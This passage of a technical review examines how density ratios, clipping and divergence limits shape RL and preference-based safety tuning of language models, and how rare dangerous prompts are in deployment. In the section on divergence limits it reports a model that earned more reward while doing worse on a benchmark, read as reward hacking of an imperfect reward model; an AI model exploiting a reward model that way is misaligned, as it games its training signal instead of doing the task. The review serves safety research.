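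Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the tokens that the clip blocked usually had a probability below 0.15. They also list the 50 tokens it blocked most often in rewarded responses and the 50 it blocked most often in penalised ones. The lists include "Wait", "Since" and many digits, and Qi and colleagues conclude that the clip interferes with tokens that matter for reasoning. But the lists also include "the", "to" and punctuation. Common tokens tend to rank high in raw counts, so the share of each token's occurrences that the clip blocked would be better evidence.

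Their experiment is more convincing. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics and removed the clip only for tokens with a probability below 0.1, which made learning substantially faster. Removing only the upper limit for these tokens kept the outputs varied but sped up learning little. Removing only the lower limit sped up early learning, but the outputs then became too uniform and performance fell. Removing both limits worked best. These results fit the finding in the title of *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

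The clip acts more often when the model moves further between batches. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) reports that ratios stayed mostly between 0.95 and 1.05 throughout training on human preferences, so the clip almost never acted. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes from a mathematical analysis that clipping doesn't change the main course of learning when the steps are much smaller than the clip limits.

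### Why developers keep a limit

Without a limit on the ratios, a few tokens can dominate an update. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues, 2026) notes that tokens unlikely under the sampling model can have ratios many orders of magnitude above 1. A token whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 has a ratio of 100, so it counts as much as a hundred tokens with a ratio of 1.

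Unlikely tokens have larger gradients even when every ratio is 1. The gradient with respect to a token's own raw score is proportional to 1 minus the token's probability, so the factor is 0.99 for a token with probability 0.01 and 0.1 for a token with probability 0.9. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) argues for reducing the influence of unlikely tokens for this reason. Other researchers got good results by concentrating on uncertain tokens, which are often unlikely ones.

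*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* attributes the disagreement to the number of updates per batch, which was 2 in the first case and 16 in the second. With few updates, the ratios stay near 1 and unlikely tokens dominate, but with many updates, the clip blocks a large share of the unlikely tokens and likely ones dominate.

Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least some of the time, so a stable method should approach a perfect score. Weighting by the ratio with no limit eventually made performance collapse, even at a very low learning rate.

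They then looked for the smallest restriction that would prevent the collapse, and found that blocking updates to penalised tokens whose probability had fallen by at least 0.5 was enough. These made up no more than 0.5% of all updates. A token's probability can fall by 0.5 only if it started at 0.5 or more, so the damage in this experiment came from likely tokens. The usual clip would also have blocked these updates, because their ratios were at most 0.5. The result supports having a limit, but not making it strictest for unlikely tokens.

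A tighter clip doesn't always help. In *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026), tightening the clip's lower limit removed the most extreme updates to a 3-billion-parameter model, but training still collapsed.

### Limits on divergence instead of ratios

Qi and colleagues propose limiting how much probability an update moves. They measure this with the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute changes in probability over all possible next tokens. Computing it exactly takes too much memory, so the simplest version uses only the change in the sampled token's probability. The rule blocks an update if that change exceeds a threshold and the update would increase it further.

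| Probability when sampled | Range under ratio limits of 0.8 and 1.28 | Range under a divergence limit of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0008 to 0.00128 | 0 to 0.151 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 to 0.128 | 0 to 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.64 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 0.99 | 0.792 to 1 | 0.84 to 1 |

The divergence limit lets a token's probability grow from 0.001 by a factor of 151 within one batch, but it restricts a token at 0.99 more tightly than the clip does. Whether it is tighter at 0.99 depends on the threshold. Qi and colleagues object that the clip lets a token fall from 0.99 to 0.80, but the threshold of 0.2 that they used in most of their larger runs also allows this.

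In five larger experiments on about 13,000 mathematics problems, training was faster and more stable with the divergence limit than with GRPO using a raised upper limit. Qi and colleagues also trained two models on general preference data, with responses scored by a reward model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, one model's length-adjusted win rate rose from 59% to 77% with GRPO and to 81% with the divergence limit. Later versions of that model earned more reward but did worse on AlpacaEval, which they interpret as reward hacking. A looser limit can therefore also lead a model to exploit an imperfect reward model sooner.

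### A cap set by the effective sample size

Fakoor and colleagues replace the fixed clip with a cap that depends on the batch. They compute e, the effective sample size of the token ratios as a fraction of the number of tokens. Each token's weight is the smaller of its ratio r and e, so no token loses its gradient completely. They also add a penalty of strength 1 − e for moving away from the sampling model. If every ratio is 1, then e is 1 and the update is the same as GRPO's. If 99 tokens have a ratio of 1 and one unlikely token has become ten times likelier, e is about 0.60 and all 100 tokens get that weight.

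The main attraction is that the developer has no clip range to choose. In single training runs on mathematics, the average reward over the last five steps was:

| Model | GRPO, clip 0.2 | GRPO, clip 0.4 | GRPO, clip 0.6 | Effective-sample-size cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.196 | 0.467 | 0.514 | 0.510 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.241 | 0.268 | 0.263 | 0.263 |

Without any tuning, the cap did about as well as the best clip. However, all the trained versions of the larger model, including the one trained with the cap, scored below the untrained model on held-out problems when they could write long answers. The developers had trained them on much shorter answers.

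The token ratio may not be needed as a correction when the model changes slowly. In *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) set every ratio to 1 while training a 4-billion-parameter model, and the final accuracy was comparable. The average ratio per response had been about 1.0004. They argue that the ratio mainly determines how a response's reward is divided among its tokens, and that the resulting division is poor. If the probability of a token in a good response has fallen from 0.9 to 0.1, its weight is 1/9, although it is the token whose probability most needs to rise.

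The token ratio is also an incomplete correction because it ignores the earlier tokens in the response. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the ratios of all tokens up to the current one, which removes this bias but makes the ratio more variable later in the response. If the tokens' log ratios are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.01, the log of the product has a standard deviation of 0.1 after 100 tokens and 1 after 10,000. The method therefore widens the clip limits in proportion to the square root of the token's position. It had the best average score on mathematics problems for both model sizes tested.

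### When sampling and training software disagree

The token ratio may differ from 1 before any learning takes place, because the software that samples responses and the software that updates the model can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, measured this difference for the first token of a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to 500 questions. They compared several ways of running the model against a 32-bit reference.

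| Sampling setup | Ratio off by more than 0.05 | Ratio off by more than 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit format with finer rounding (FP16) | under 0.1% | 0% |
| 16-bit format with coarser rounding (BF16) | 11.5% | 0.2% |
| 8-bit parameters (FP8) | 34.7% | 10.7% |

Wu and Xu expect a clip of 0.2 to act on about one token in ten at the first update when the parameters are 8-bit. The share of blocked updates should be smaller, because the clip blocks the update for a token with a high ratio only when the advantage is positive, and for one with a low ratio only when the advantage is negative.

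Weighting by the ratio can correct for the mismatch. In a simplified calculation with advantages they chose themselves, Wu and Xu found that ignoring the mismatch biased the gradient by 3.1% in the coarser 16-bit format and 11.4% with 8-bit parameters. Weighting each token by its ratio, with the weights truncated to between 0.8 and 1.2, reduced the bias to 0.05% and 5.5%.

Qi and colleagues, however, found that over whole training runs, truncating the ratios at 3 made training collapse sooner than leaving them untruncated, possibly because it weakened the signal from unlikely tokens. The two findings are compatible, because a small bias in one update is weak evidence of how errors build up over hundreds. Training was stable when they combined the divergence limit with ratios based on the probabilities that the sampling software had recorded, but collapsed when they based the limit on probabilities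 that the training software had recomputed.

Fakoor and colleagues also used the recorded probabilities. With 8-bit sampling and 16-bit training of an 8-billion-parameter model, GRPO and their method both reached a reward of about 0.55 at step 16. GRPO's reward then fell below 0.1 by step 27, while the effective-sample-size cap kept their method's reward above 0.49 until step 35. On a smaller model, neither method deteriorated. The cap didn't prevent a collapse when the researchers sampled responses with less randomness than usual.

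### Does clipping slow the learning of rare safe behaviour?

These experiments mostly measured mathematics and reasoning, and none counted refusals, so any conclusion about safety is an inference. It concerns safe responses that the model rarely gives, whether or not the prompt is rare. For example, the clip could slow the model's improvement if it refuses a common request only once in a thousand attempts. The upper limit can't block the tokens of a refusal that the model already gives 99% of the time, even if the request is very unusual.

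Suppose a refusal begins with a token with probability 0.001, and the rest follows almost automatically. If each batch can raise that probability by at most 28%, raising it above 0.5 takes 26 successful batches. A divergence limit of 0.15 would allow the same change in four batches.

The model must also produce a refusal before training can reward it. With eight responses per prompt, only 0.8% of groups initially contain a refusal, so the first would take about 125 groups on average. Later refusals come faster as the probability rises, and all 26 steps would take about 580 groups. Without the clip, learning would still take about 125 groups even if a single update could teach the model to refuse, so the clip slows learning by a factor of less than five in this example. The effect is probably smaller in practice, because one update rarely changes a probability that much and the model also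 learns to refuse from other prompts.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, provide the closest evidence from safety tuning. They trained reasoning models with GRPO on harmful prompts, rewarding safe responses with 1 and unsafe ones with 0. In half of the groups, all eight responses were unsafe. Their rewards were therefore equal, so every advantage was zero and the group provided no learning signal. Clipping had no effect on these groups because a zero advantage multiplied by any ratio is still zero.

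They also identify a risk in adding an entropy bonus, which some developers use to encourage varied outputs. If every response the model is likely to give is unsafe, the bonus only spreads probability over more kinds of unsafe response. Raising the upper clip limit also tends to increase variety, so it might have a similar side effect, though nobody has shown this for refusals.

Looser limits could also help a model learn unsafe behaviour. If the reward model mistakenly gives a high score to a rare harmful response, the clip slows the rise in that response's probability, as it does for a rare refusal. So the effect of looser limits on safety depends on how often the reward model scores rare responses correctly.

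A direct test would train the same model on the same harmful prompts with several clip limits and count the refusals. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) makes a related comparison between GRPO and DAPO for training a safety classifier. But besides changing the clip, DAPO discards groups in which all the responses score about the same, and its training ended early because it discarded so many. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the clip.

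Chen and colleagues' remedy includes training the model to reproduce a supplied safe response to each harmful prompt. This part of the loss has no token ratio or clip, and it works even if the model would never have sampled a refusal. The full method also changes the rewards, the selection of responses and the KL penalty. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, 38% of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's responses were harmful before training, 33% after GRPO and 3% after the full method. For an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, GRPO did slightly better, with 19% of responses harmful after GRPO and 21% after the full method.

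## Which safety tuning methods depend on a density ratio

Many methods for safety tuning language models use a density ratio, but it is almost always between two distributions of responses to the same prompt. None of the common objectives includes the ratio between the distributions of deployment prompts and training prompts, which developers would have to estimate where the two overlap little.

### Methods without a ratio

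Supervised fine-tuning on refusals has no density ratio in its objective. For a harmful prompt x and a refusal y, the loss is −log π(y given x), and the developer averages it over the training set, weighting every example equally. If the model gives the refusal a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6, regardless of the probability any other model gives that refusal.

The developer also decides how many harmful prompts to include, and this choice acts like a prompt weight. Suppose a developer collects enough class A requests, the rare dangerous kind from the earlier examples, to raise their share of a 100,000-prompt training set from 0.00001 to 0.001. The set then has 100 different class A requests instead of one, and together they affect the loss as much as a single request with a weight of 100. The developer doesn't need to estimate a ratio to do this, and can make the share of harmful prompts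 much larger than it is in deployment. In *The Missing Half*, for example, harmful questions made up half of the small training set.

### DPO as ratio estimation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The derivation starts from the RLHF objective, which is the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. As *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* sets out, the best model for a reward r is

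π*(y given x) = π_ref(y given x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging turns the reward into a log response ratio:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y given x) / π_ref(y given x)] + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible response. But the usual model of human preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, needs only differences in reward. It puts the probability that people prefer response y_w to response y_l at σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Both responses answer the same prompt, so log Z(x) cancels and the loss is

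−log σ(β log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)])

For example, suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response, y_w, by 2 nats and lowered that of the other response by 3. The difference between these changes is 5, and multiplying by β gives 0.5. The model's implied probability that people prefer y_w is therefore σ(0.5), or 62%, and the loss is 0.47.

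The developer computes both response ratios exactly, but training also fits them to something unknown. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* shows that DPO is logistic ratio estimation, where the unknown ratio is the odds that people prefer one response to the other. At the optimum,

π*(y_w)/π*(y_l) = π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l) × (odds of preferring y_w)^(1/β)

If 80% of people prefer y_w, the odds are 4, and with β = 0.1 the last factor is 4^10, or about a million. If 90% prefer it, the factor is about 3,300 times larger. If everyone prefers it, no finite ratio is correct and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, as it does for a classifier whose two samples are easy to separate. When a data set has only one judgement per pair, every pair looks unanimous.

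Overlap here means disagreement among raters, so there is least overlap where raters agree most. For example, almost everyone would prefer a refusal over instructions for making a nerve agent. Overestimating the ratio for that pair of responses pushes the model further towards refusing, so the error does little harm as long as the label is right.

### Fitting the ratio of rejected to preferred responses

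The Bradley–Terry model can't represent every pattern of preferences. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of rewards fits, because the three differences in reward have to add up to zero. Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, drop the preference model and estimate a density ratio directly. Their method, DDRO, uses single responses that people have marked as preferred or rejected. Let p₊ be the distribution of preferred responses to a prompt and p₋ the distribution of rejected ones. DDRO assumes that the reference model produces a mixture of the two,

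π_ref = α p₊ + (1 − α) p₋

with the same α for every prompt. The goal is a model π that matches p₊. For such a model, p₋/p₊ equals (π_ref/π − α)/(1 − α), which the developer can compute, so DDRO fits this expression to the data with the logistic loss.

Higuchi and Suzuki found that the gradient spiked during training. The loss formula shows one way this can happen. Let α be 0.5 and r be the response ratio π/π_ref for a rejected response. The loss on that response is log 2 − log(2 − r), and its gradient with respect to log π is r/(2 − r). The gradient is 1 at the start of training, when r is 1, but rises to 19 when r is 1.9 and 199 when r is 1.99. The loss is infinite at r = 2. For a 500-token response, an average increase in log probability of only 0.0014 nats per token doubles the response's probability, so training on other examples could accidentally push r to 2.

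They suppressed the spikes by passing each example's loss through a smoothing function, log σ, which cuts the gradient at r = 1.99 from 199 to 0.99. However, Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026) point out in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* that smoothing the loss removes the guarantee that the model converges to p₊ as data accumulate, which was DDRO's main attraction.

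Their method, RDRO, appeared in April 2026 and estimates p₊/π_ref instead. Under the mixture assumption this is a relative density ratio, so it can't exceed 1/α, and the model's version of it is the response ratio r. Each example's gradient multiplier is also bounded. For a preferred response, the multiplier is (1 + α)r/(1 + r) − 1, which lies between −1 and α. For a rejected response, it is (1 − α)r/(1 + r), which lies between 0 and 1 − α.

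Both methods have an error bound on the squared difference between π and p₊, averaged over preferred responses. The bounds have similar forms but very different leading factors:

| Method | Leading factor | Value at α = 0.5 and m = 10^−20 |
|---|---|---|
| DDRO | 2(1 − α)²/(α²m²μ) | 2 × 10^40/μ |
| RDRO | 2/(αμ) | 4/μ |

Here μ measures the curvature of the convex function that defines the loss, and m is the smallest probability of any preferred response under p₊. A 20-token response with a probability of 0.1 per token has a probability of 10^−20. Since the squared difference can't exceed 1, DDRO's bound is useless when m is that small.

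RDRO's bound does not depend on m, but for long responses the squared difference it limits can be small even when the model is poor. For example, if no preferred response has a probability above 10^−20, a model that never gives any of them has a squared difference of at most 10^−40.

The ceiling of 1/α also limits how much training can increase refusals of harmful requests. Takahashi and colleagues set α to the share of preferred responses in the data, which was 0.39 in one data set. The loss therefore stops raising the probability of a preferred response once it reaches 2.6 times its probability under the reference model. Suppose there are only two possible responses to a harmful request, and the reference model refuses with a probability of 0.001 and otherwise complies. The loss on that prompt is lowest when the trained model refuses with a probability of about 0.0026. The mixture assumption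 is wrong here because acceptable responses make up 0.1% of the reference model's output for this prompt instead of 39%, so the correct ratio is 1,000.

Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that α may vary between prompts and suggest estimating it for each one. They found that the choice of α made little difference to performance, but their tests measured helpfulness and reasoning, not refusals. On data with one labelled response per prompt, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of 17.3% with RDRO, 15.7% with DDRO and 9.3% with KTO, an established method for the same kind of data. RDRO and DDRO did about equally well on data with a preferred and a rejected response to each prompt.

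### A safety penalty inside the ratio

*BSO* extends DPO to data that record safety as well as helpfulness. For each pair, people mark which response is more helpful and whether each one is unsafe (s = 1) or safe (s = 0). The method subtracts a penalty C from the reward of an unsafe response, and the ideal model then satisfies

π*(y_w)/π*(y_l) = π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l) × (odds that y_w is more helpful)^(1/β) × exp(−C(s_w − s_l)/β)

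Suppose β = 1, C = 5, and 80% of people find an unsafe response more helpful than a safe one. The helpfulness factor is 4 and the safety factor is 0.0067, so their product is 0.027. The ideal model's odds of giving the safe response instead of the unsafe one are therefore 37 times the reference model's.

Any Bregman loss can fit this ratio. Using the logistic loss results in SafeDPO, an earlier method whose safety term was originally a heuristic margin.

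A very large C would enforce safety strictly, but it makes the exponential factor explode or vanish, which destabilizes training. *BSO* therefore changes the data first, then trains with a more moderate C. It swaps the labels in a pair if the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, and drops the pair if both are unsafe.

Dropping pairs can leave gaps in the training data. If the model that generated the data always answers class A requests unsafely, every class A pair contains two unsafe responses, and the method discards all of those pairs. The model then gets no training on the prompts it handles worst. GRPO has a similar problem when every response in a group is unsafe.

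Even the moderate penalty gives some pairs enormous weights. The preferred loss in *BSO* weights each pair by (R^(1+λ) + R^(−λ))/4. At the start of training, R is 1 for a pair of safe responses and exp(C) for a pair in which the safe response beats an unsafe one. With the reported settings of C = 30 and λ = 0.2, the first kind of pair gets a weight of 0.5 and the second about 10^15. Limiting the size of the whole gradient keeps the step small, but the pairs of safe responses in the same batch have almost no effect on its direction. By contrast, SafeDPO's logistic weight can't exceed 1.

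The proof that training recovers the ideal model assumes that the data distribution has full support, meaning that every prompt and every pair of responses has some chance of appearing. The proof also concerns the exact minimum of the average loss, so it does not determine how much data a thinly covered region would need.

The experiments used PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 training entries and 3,000 test entries. BSO balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than SafeDPO and three other methods, both on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and on a Llama model with 3 billion. On the Qwen model, a penalty of 30 worked best of the eight tested between 5 and 50, and results worsened from 40 upwards. Helpfulness and harmlessness both collapsed when λ was raised to 0.6 or more. Because the training and test prompts come from the same data set, the prompt ratio between them should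 be close to 1, so these results can't show how well BSO works on prompts that its training data cover poorly.

### Safety tuning as divergence estimation

A classifier's lowest possible loss depends on how far apart its two distributions are. With the logistic loss, it is 2 log 2, or 1.39, if they are identical, and 0 if they don't overlap. Minimising such a loss therefore also estimates a divergence between them. In *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that popular tuning methods, including RLHF and its variants, estimate a divergence between aligned responses, which are safe or preferred, and unaligned ones, which are harmful or less preferred.

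Their theory explains why a model's internal representations of safe and harmful prompts move apart during tuning. They found that data contrasting compliance with refusal produced stronger separation and safer models than ordinary preference data.

In this account, tuning is supposed to reduce the overlap between safe and harmful examples. This is different from the overlap between training prompts and deployment prompts, which a developer wants to be as large as possible. A model can separate the safe and harmful prompts in a test set very well even if neither group resembles what users send.

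*f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) applied Haldar and colleagues' measure of separation to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The measure is the Bhattacharyya distance between the clusters formed by the model's internal states at the last token of safe and harmful prompts. For densities f and g, this distance is −log ∫√(fg), which is zero when f and g are identical and grows as they separate. All the tuned versions separated the clusters more than the untuned model did, and training only on the model's own responses increased the separation least. The distance describes the clusters as a whole, so it doesn't show which side a class A prompt would fall on.

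### Reweighting the reward model's data

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply importance weighting in its original sense. A reward model learns from responses that the supervised model wrote, but during reinforcement learning it has to score responses from a model that keeps changing. Its scores become less accurate as the two models diverge. The method pauses the reinforcement learning at intervals and retrains the reward model on the same preference pairs, weighting each pair by

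[π_new(y_w)/π_old(y_w)] × [π_new(y_l)/π_old(y_l)]

where π_old is the supervised model and π_new the current one. This requires no new responses or human labels. A language model gives every response a probability above zero, so the ratio is always finite.

A finite ratio can still be far too large to use. One term in Ackermann and colleagues' error bound is the largest weight times the largest possible loss times √(2 log(2/δ)/n). With the 278,496 preference pairs in their experiments and 95% confidence, the square root is about 0.005. Once the largest weight exceeds about 194, this term alone is larger than the largest possible loss, so the bound is meaningless. A pair with a log ratio of 100 nats has a weight of about 10^43.

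In the language model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001 to flatten them. A log ratio of 100 nats then gives a weight of exp(0.1), or 1.105, and a log ratio of −100 gives 0.905. They also used a relative density ratio, which pulls the weights still closer to 1, so the weighted data are almost the same as the unweighted data.

The method still improved on standard training. The table gives the percentage of responses that a large reward model, used in place of human judges, scored higher than the data set's reference response.

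| Model and task | DPO | PPO | Corrected reward model, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 43.7 | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, summaries | 76.1 | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 64.8 | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 12.4 | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, chat | 67.6 | 66.1 | 69.5 |

Much of the gain probably comes from a second change. At each round, Ackermann and colleagues replace the reference model in the KL penalty with the latest version of the model being trained, which lets the trained model move further from where it started. In a separate comparison on summaries, PPO won 59.6% of the time, PPO with the updated reference won 67.5%, and the full method won 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three. Updating the reference without any weighting thus accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained after three rounds.

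The other 4.2 points include the effects of both retraining the reward model and the weights. They also come from single runs, and in the main experiment, results for the same model had a standard deviation of two to three points between runs. Exponents between 0.001 and 0.03 gave win rates of 70% to 74% with no clear trend. Retraining the reward model with equal weights would show whether the response ratio contributes anything.

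### Responses that the preference data leave out

DPO never samples from the model during training, so its loss doesn't reflect changes in the probability of responses outside the data. Suppose a reference model responds to a harmful prompt with a refusal 30% of the time, a vague answer 30% of the time and full instructions 40% of the time. The preference data compare only the refusal with the vague answer. The following two models have the same DPO loss, because in both the log ratio of the refusal's probability to the vague answer's is 5 nats higher than in the reference model.

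| Response | Reference model | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.30 | 0.596 | 0.002 |
| Vague answer | 0.30 | 0.004 | 0.00001 |
| Full instructions | 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.998 |

PPO would sample the full instructions from Model 2 almost every time. The reward model could then penalise them, and the KL penalty would also count the shift towards them. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), by Song and colleagues, analyses this difference between PPO and DPO. According to Ackermann and colleagues, it compares them under different assumptions about which responses the original model covers, and proposes a method that brings DPO's performance closer to PPO's.

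*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses the chi-squared divergence to keep the model near the reference. KL divergence averages the log of the response ratio over the new model's responses, while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. A response that has become 1,000 times more likely counts as 6.9 in the KL average and as 1,000 in the chi-squared average, so the chi-squared penalty discourages extreme ratios much more strongly.

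If the penalty strength is suitable and the model can represent the ideal one, the bound on the reward lost relative to the ideal model is 8ε√K, where ε is the statistical error in fitting the preferences and K is a coverage coefficient, roughly the average response ratio between the ideal model and the reference model. If ε is 0.01, the bound is 0.16 for K = 4 and 0.8 for K = 100. For a prompt that the ideal model always refuses and the reference model refuses once in a thousand attempts, K is about 1,000, and keeping the bound at 0.16 requires an ε about 16 times smaller than 0.01. The guarantee is therefore weaker for safe behaviour that the reference model rarely produces, even though the developer can compute every response ratio exactly.

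### Where the prompt distribution drops out

None of these ratios depends on how often users send a prompt.

| Method | Ratio in the objective | How the developer obtains it | Treatment of the prompt distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | None | Not needed | Follows the training mix |
| PPO and GRPO | Current model to sampling model | Computes it | Same prompt on both sides |
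| DPO, SafeDPO and BSO | New model to reference model | Computes it and fits it to preferences | Same prompt on both sides |
| DDRO | Rejected to preferred responses | Fits it to labelled responses | Assumed equal in both data sets |
| RDRO | Preferred responses to reference model | Fits it to labelled responses | Assumed equal in both data sets |
| Corrected reward model | New model to supervised model | Computes it | Cancels |

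*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* defines a prompt distribution but omits it from later formulas to simplify the notation. Ackermann and colleagues include the prompt distribution in both the numerator and the denominator of their weight, where it cancels. This is valid for their purpose because they want to correct for a change in the model while the prompts stay the same.

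The equality that DDRO and RDRO assume could easily fail in safety data. Suppose harmful prompts make up 50% of the rejected examples but only 10% of the preferred ones, because the model that wrote the responses usually complied. The ratio of rejected to preferred examples then contains an extra factor of 5 (0.5/0.1) for every response to a harmful prompt. DDRO would include that factor in its ratio for the responses themselves, so even a good refusal would get a rejected-to-preferred ratio five times too high.

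Correcting for a shift in prompts would require multiplying each pair's loss by w(x), which is 100 for a class A pair. The standard objectives omit this factor, which is equivalent to setting the prompt ratio to 1. Errors in estimating the ratio therefore can't affect them, but a model trained with them may do poorly on class A because they ignore the true ratio.

Premise 2 therefore holds for response ratios in many methods, but it holds for prompt ratios only in the looser sense that the training prompts affect how well the model performs in deployment.

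### Methods that compare the prompts themselves

Importance resampling uses a prompt ratio. The developer estimates the density ratio between the target and a large pool of examples, then draws a training set from the pool, with each example's probability proportional to its ratio. If a pool of a million prompts contains ten from class A, each with a ratio of 100, a resampled set of 100,000 will contain about 100 class A prompts, or about ten copies of each original. Resampling therefore has the same limits as weighting.

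*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) adapts a reward model to new prompts and responses without estimating a density ratio. Its method, DIAL, uses labelled preferences from a source domain and only unlabelled text from the target domain. DIAL trains one part of the network, the critic, to distinguish source embeddings from target embeddings, and trains the language model to produce embeddings that the critic can't distinguish. It trains another part of the network on the source labels to predict preferences.

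The critic measures the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Wu and Choudhury chose it because, unlike KL divergence, it remains meaningful when the two distributions don't overlap. Reward models trained on English preferences and tested on Korean, Thai and Chinese translations improved in accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1%.

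DIAL also raised accuracy on CValues, a safety data set, from 84.5% to 92.0% with ten labelled examples and about 130,000 unlabelled ones. But the labelled and unlabelled examples came from the same distribution, so the experiment tested learning from few labels and not how DIAL handles a different kind of prompt.

Wu and Choudhury prove that the reward model's target error is at most its source error plus K/2 times the Wasserstein distance, where K limits how quickly the reward can change between nearby inputs. The Wasserstein distance is an average, so it can obscure class A just as the effective sample size did. If class A makes up 0.1% of the target and its embeddings lie 10 units from the nearest source embedding, while everything else matches, the distance is only about 0.01. Moving those embeddings closer to the source wouldn't necessarily help. The reward model might then score a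 class A request like the ordinary chemistry question next to it, and reward the language model for answering.

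## Whether safety-critical prompts lie where overlap is thin

Class A's density ratio of 100 is an assumption, and premise 3 is that real safety-critical prompts resemble Class A. Testing that premise requires knowing each kind of prompt's share of deployment traffic and its share of the training data. Developers publish a few deployment figures and very little about their training data, so most ratios have to combine one company's deployment figures with figures from another group's training set. These ratios are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best.

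### How often people send dangerous prompts

Some of the clearest deployment figures concern mental health. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, 0.03% suggest heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 0.01% suggest psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the groups. About 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, seven times the share of messages. The share of messages is the better match for training sets because they consist of prompts.

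At such low levels, detection errors can distort the density ratio. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease. Suppose a detector catches every message about suicide but also wrongly flags 0.05% of the others. If the true share is 0.05%, the measured share will be about 0.10%, and the estimated ratio will be twice its true value.

Public collections of conversations give much larger numbers. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of user messages in the collection that *ShareChat* (2025) describes, compared with 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 6.05% in WildChat, a set of a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. But the tool detects toxic content, including a lot of abuse and sexual material that isn't safety-critical, and it can miss a polite request for a dangerous recipe.

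*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, counting disallowed outputs rather than dangerous prompts. For GPT-5.4, it found 110 outputs with disallowed sexual content per 100,000 turns, 16 that helped with violent wrongdoing and 3.7 involving self-harm. These counts depend both on how often people ask and on how often the model fails, so they can be far below the number of dangerous prompts. For example, OpenAI's earlier estimate for suicidal messages amounts to 50 per 100,000, compared with the 3.7 self-harm outputs found here. Changes in the counts are also a poor guide to changes in the prompts. Extremist outputs rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 turns when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, probably more because of the model than its users.

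Requests for help with biological weapons seem much rarer still. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a model Anthropic used to review those chats flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, or about 9 per million. Anthropic's own teams produced 757 of them. The figure is only a rough guide to deployment, because contractors aren't the public and some have the job of attacking the model.

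Class A makes up 0.1% of deployment prompts, twice the share of suicidal messages and about 100 times the share of flagged biology chats.

### What safety training sets contain

Research papers describe their training sets in more detail than developers do. *TRACE* (2026) trains on 400 harmful requests, and some methods in its comparison add 400 ordinary instructions. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) combines 1,844 harmful prompts with 1,000 harmless ones that look harmful and 2,600 that test traits such as power-seeking. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses 8,000 single prompts from BeaverTails, a public safety data set, and 8,000 multi-turn conversations from other sources.

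| Training set | Harmful share | Form |
|---|---|---|
| *TRACE* | 100%, or 50% with the ordinary instructions | Single requests |
| *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* | 34% | Single prompts |
| BeaverTails sample | 50% | Single prompts, median 12 tokens |
| Multi-turn sample | 50% | Conversations, median 2,097 tokens |

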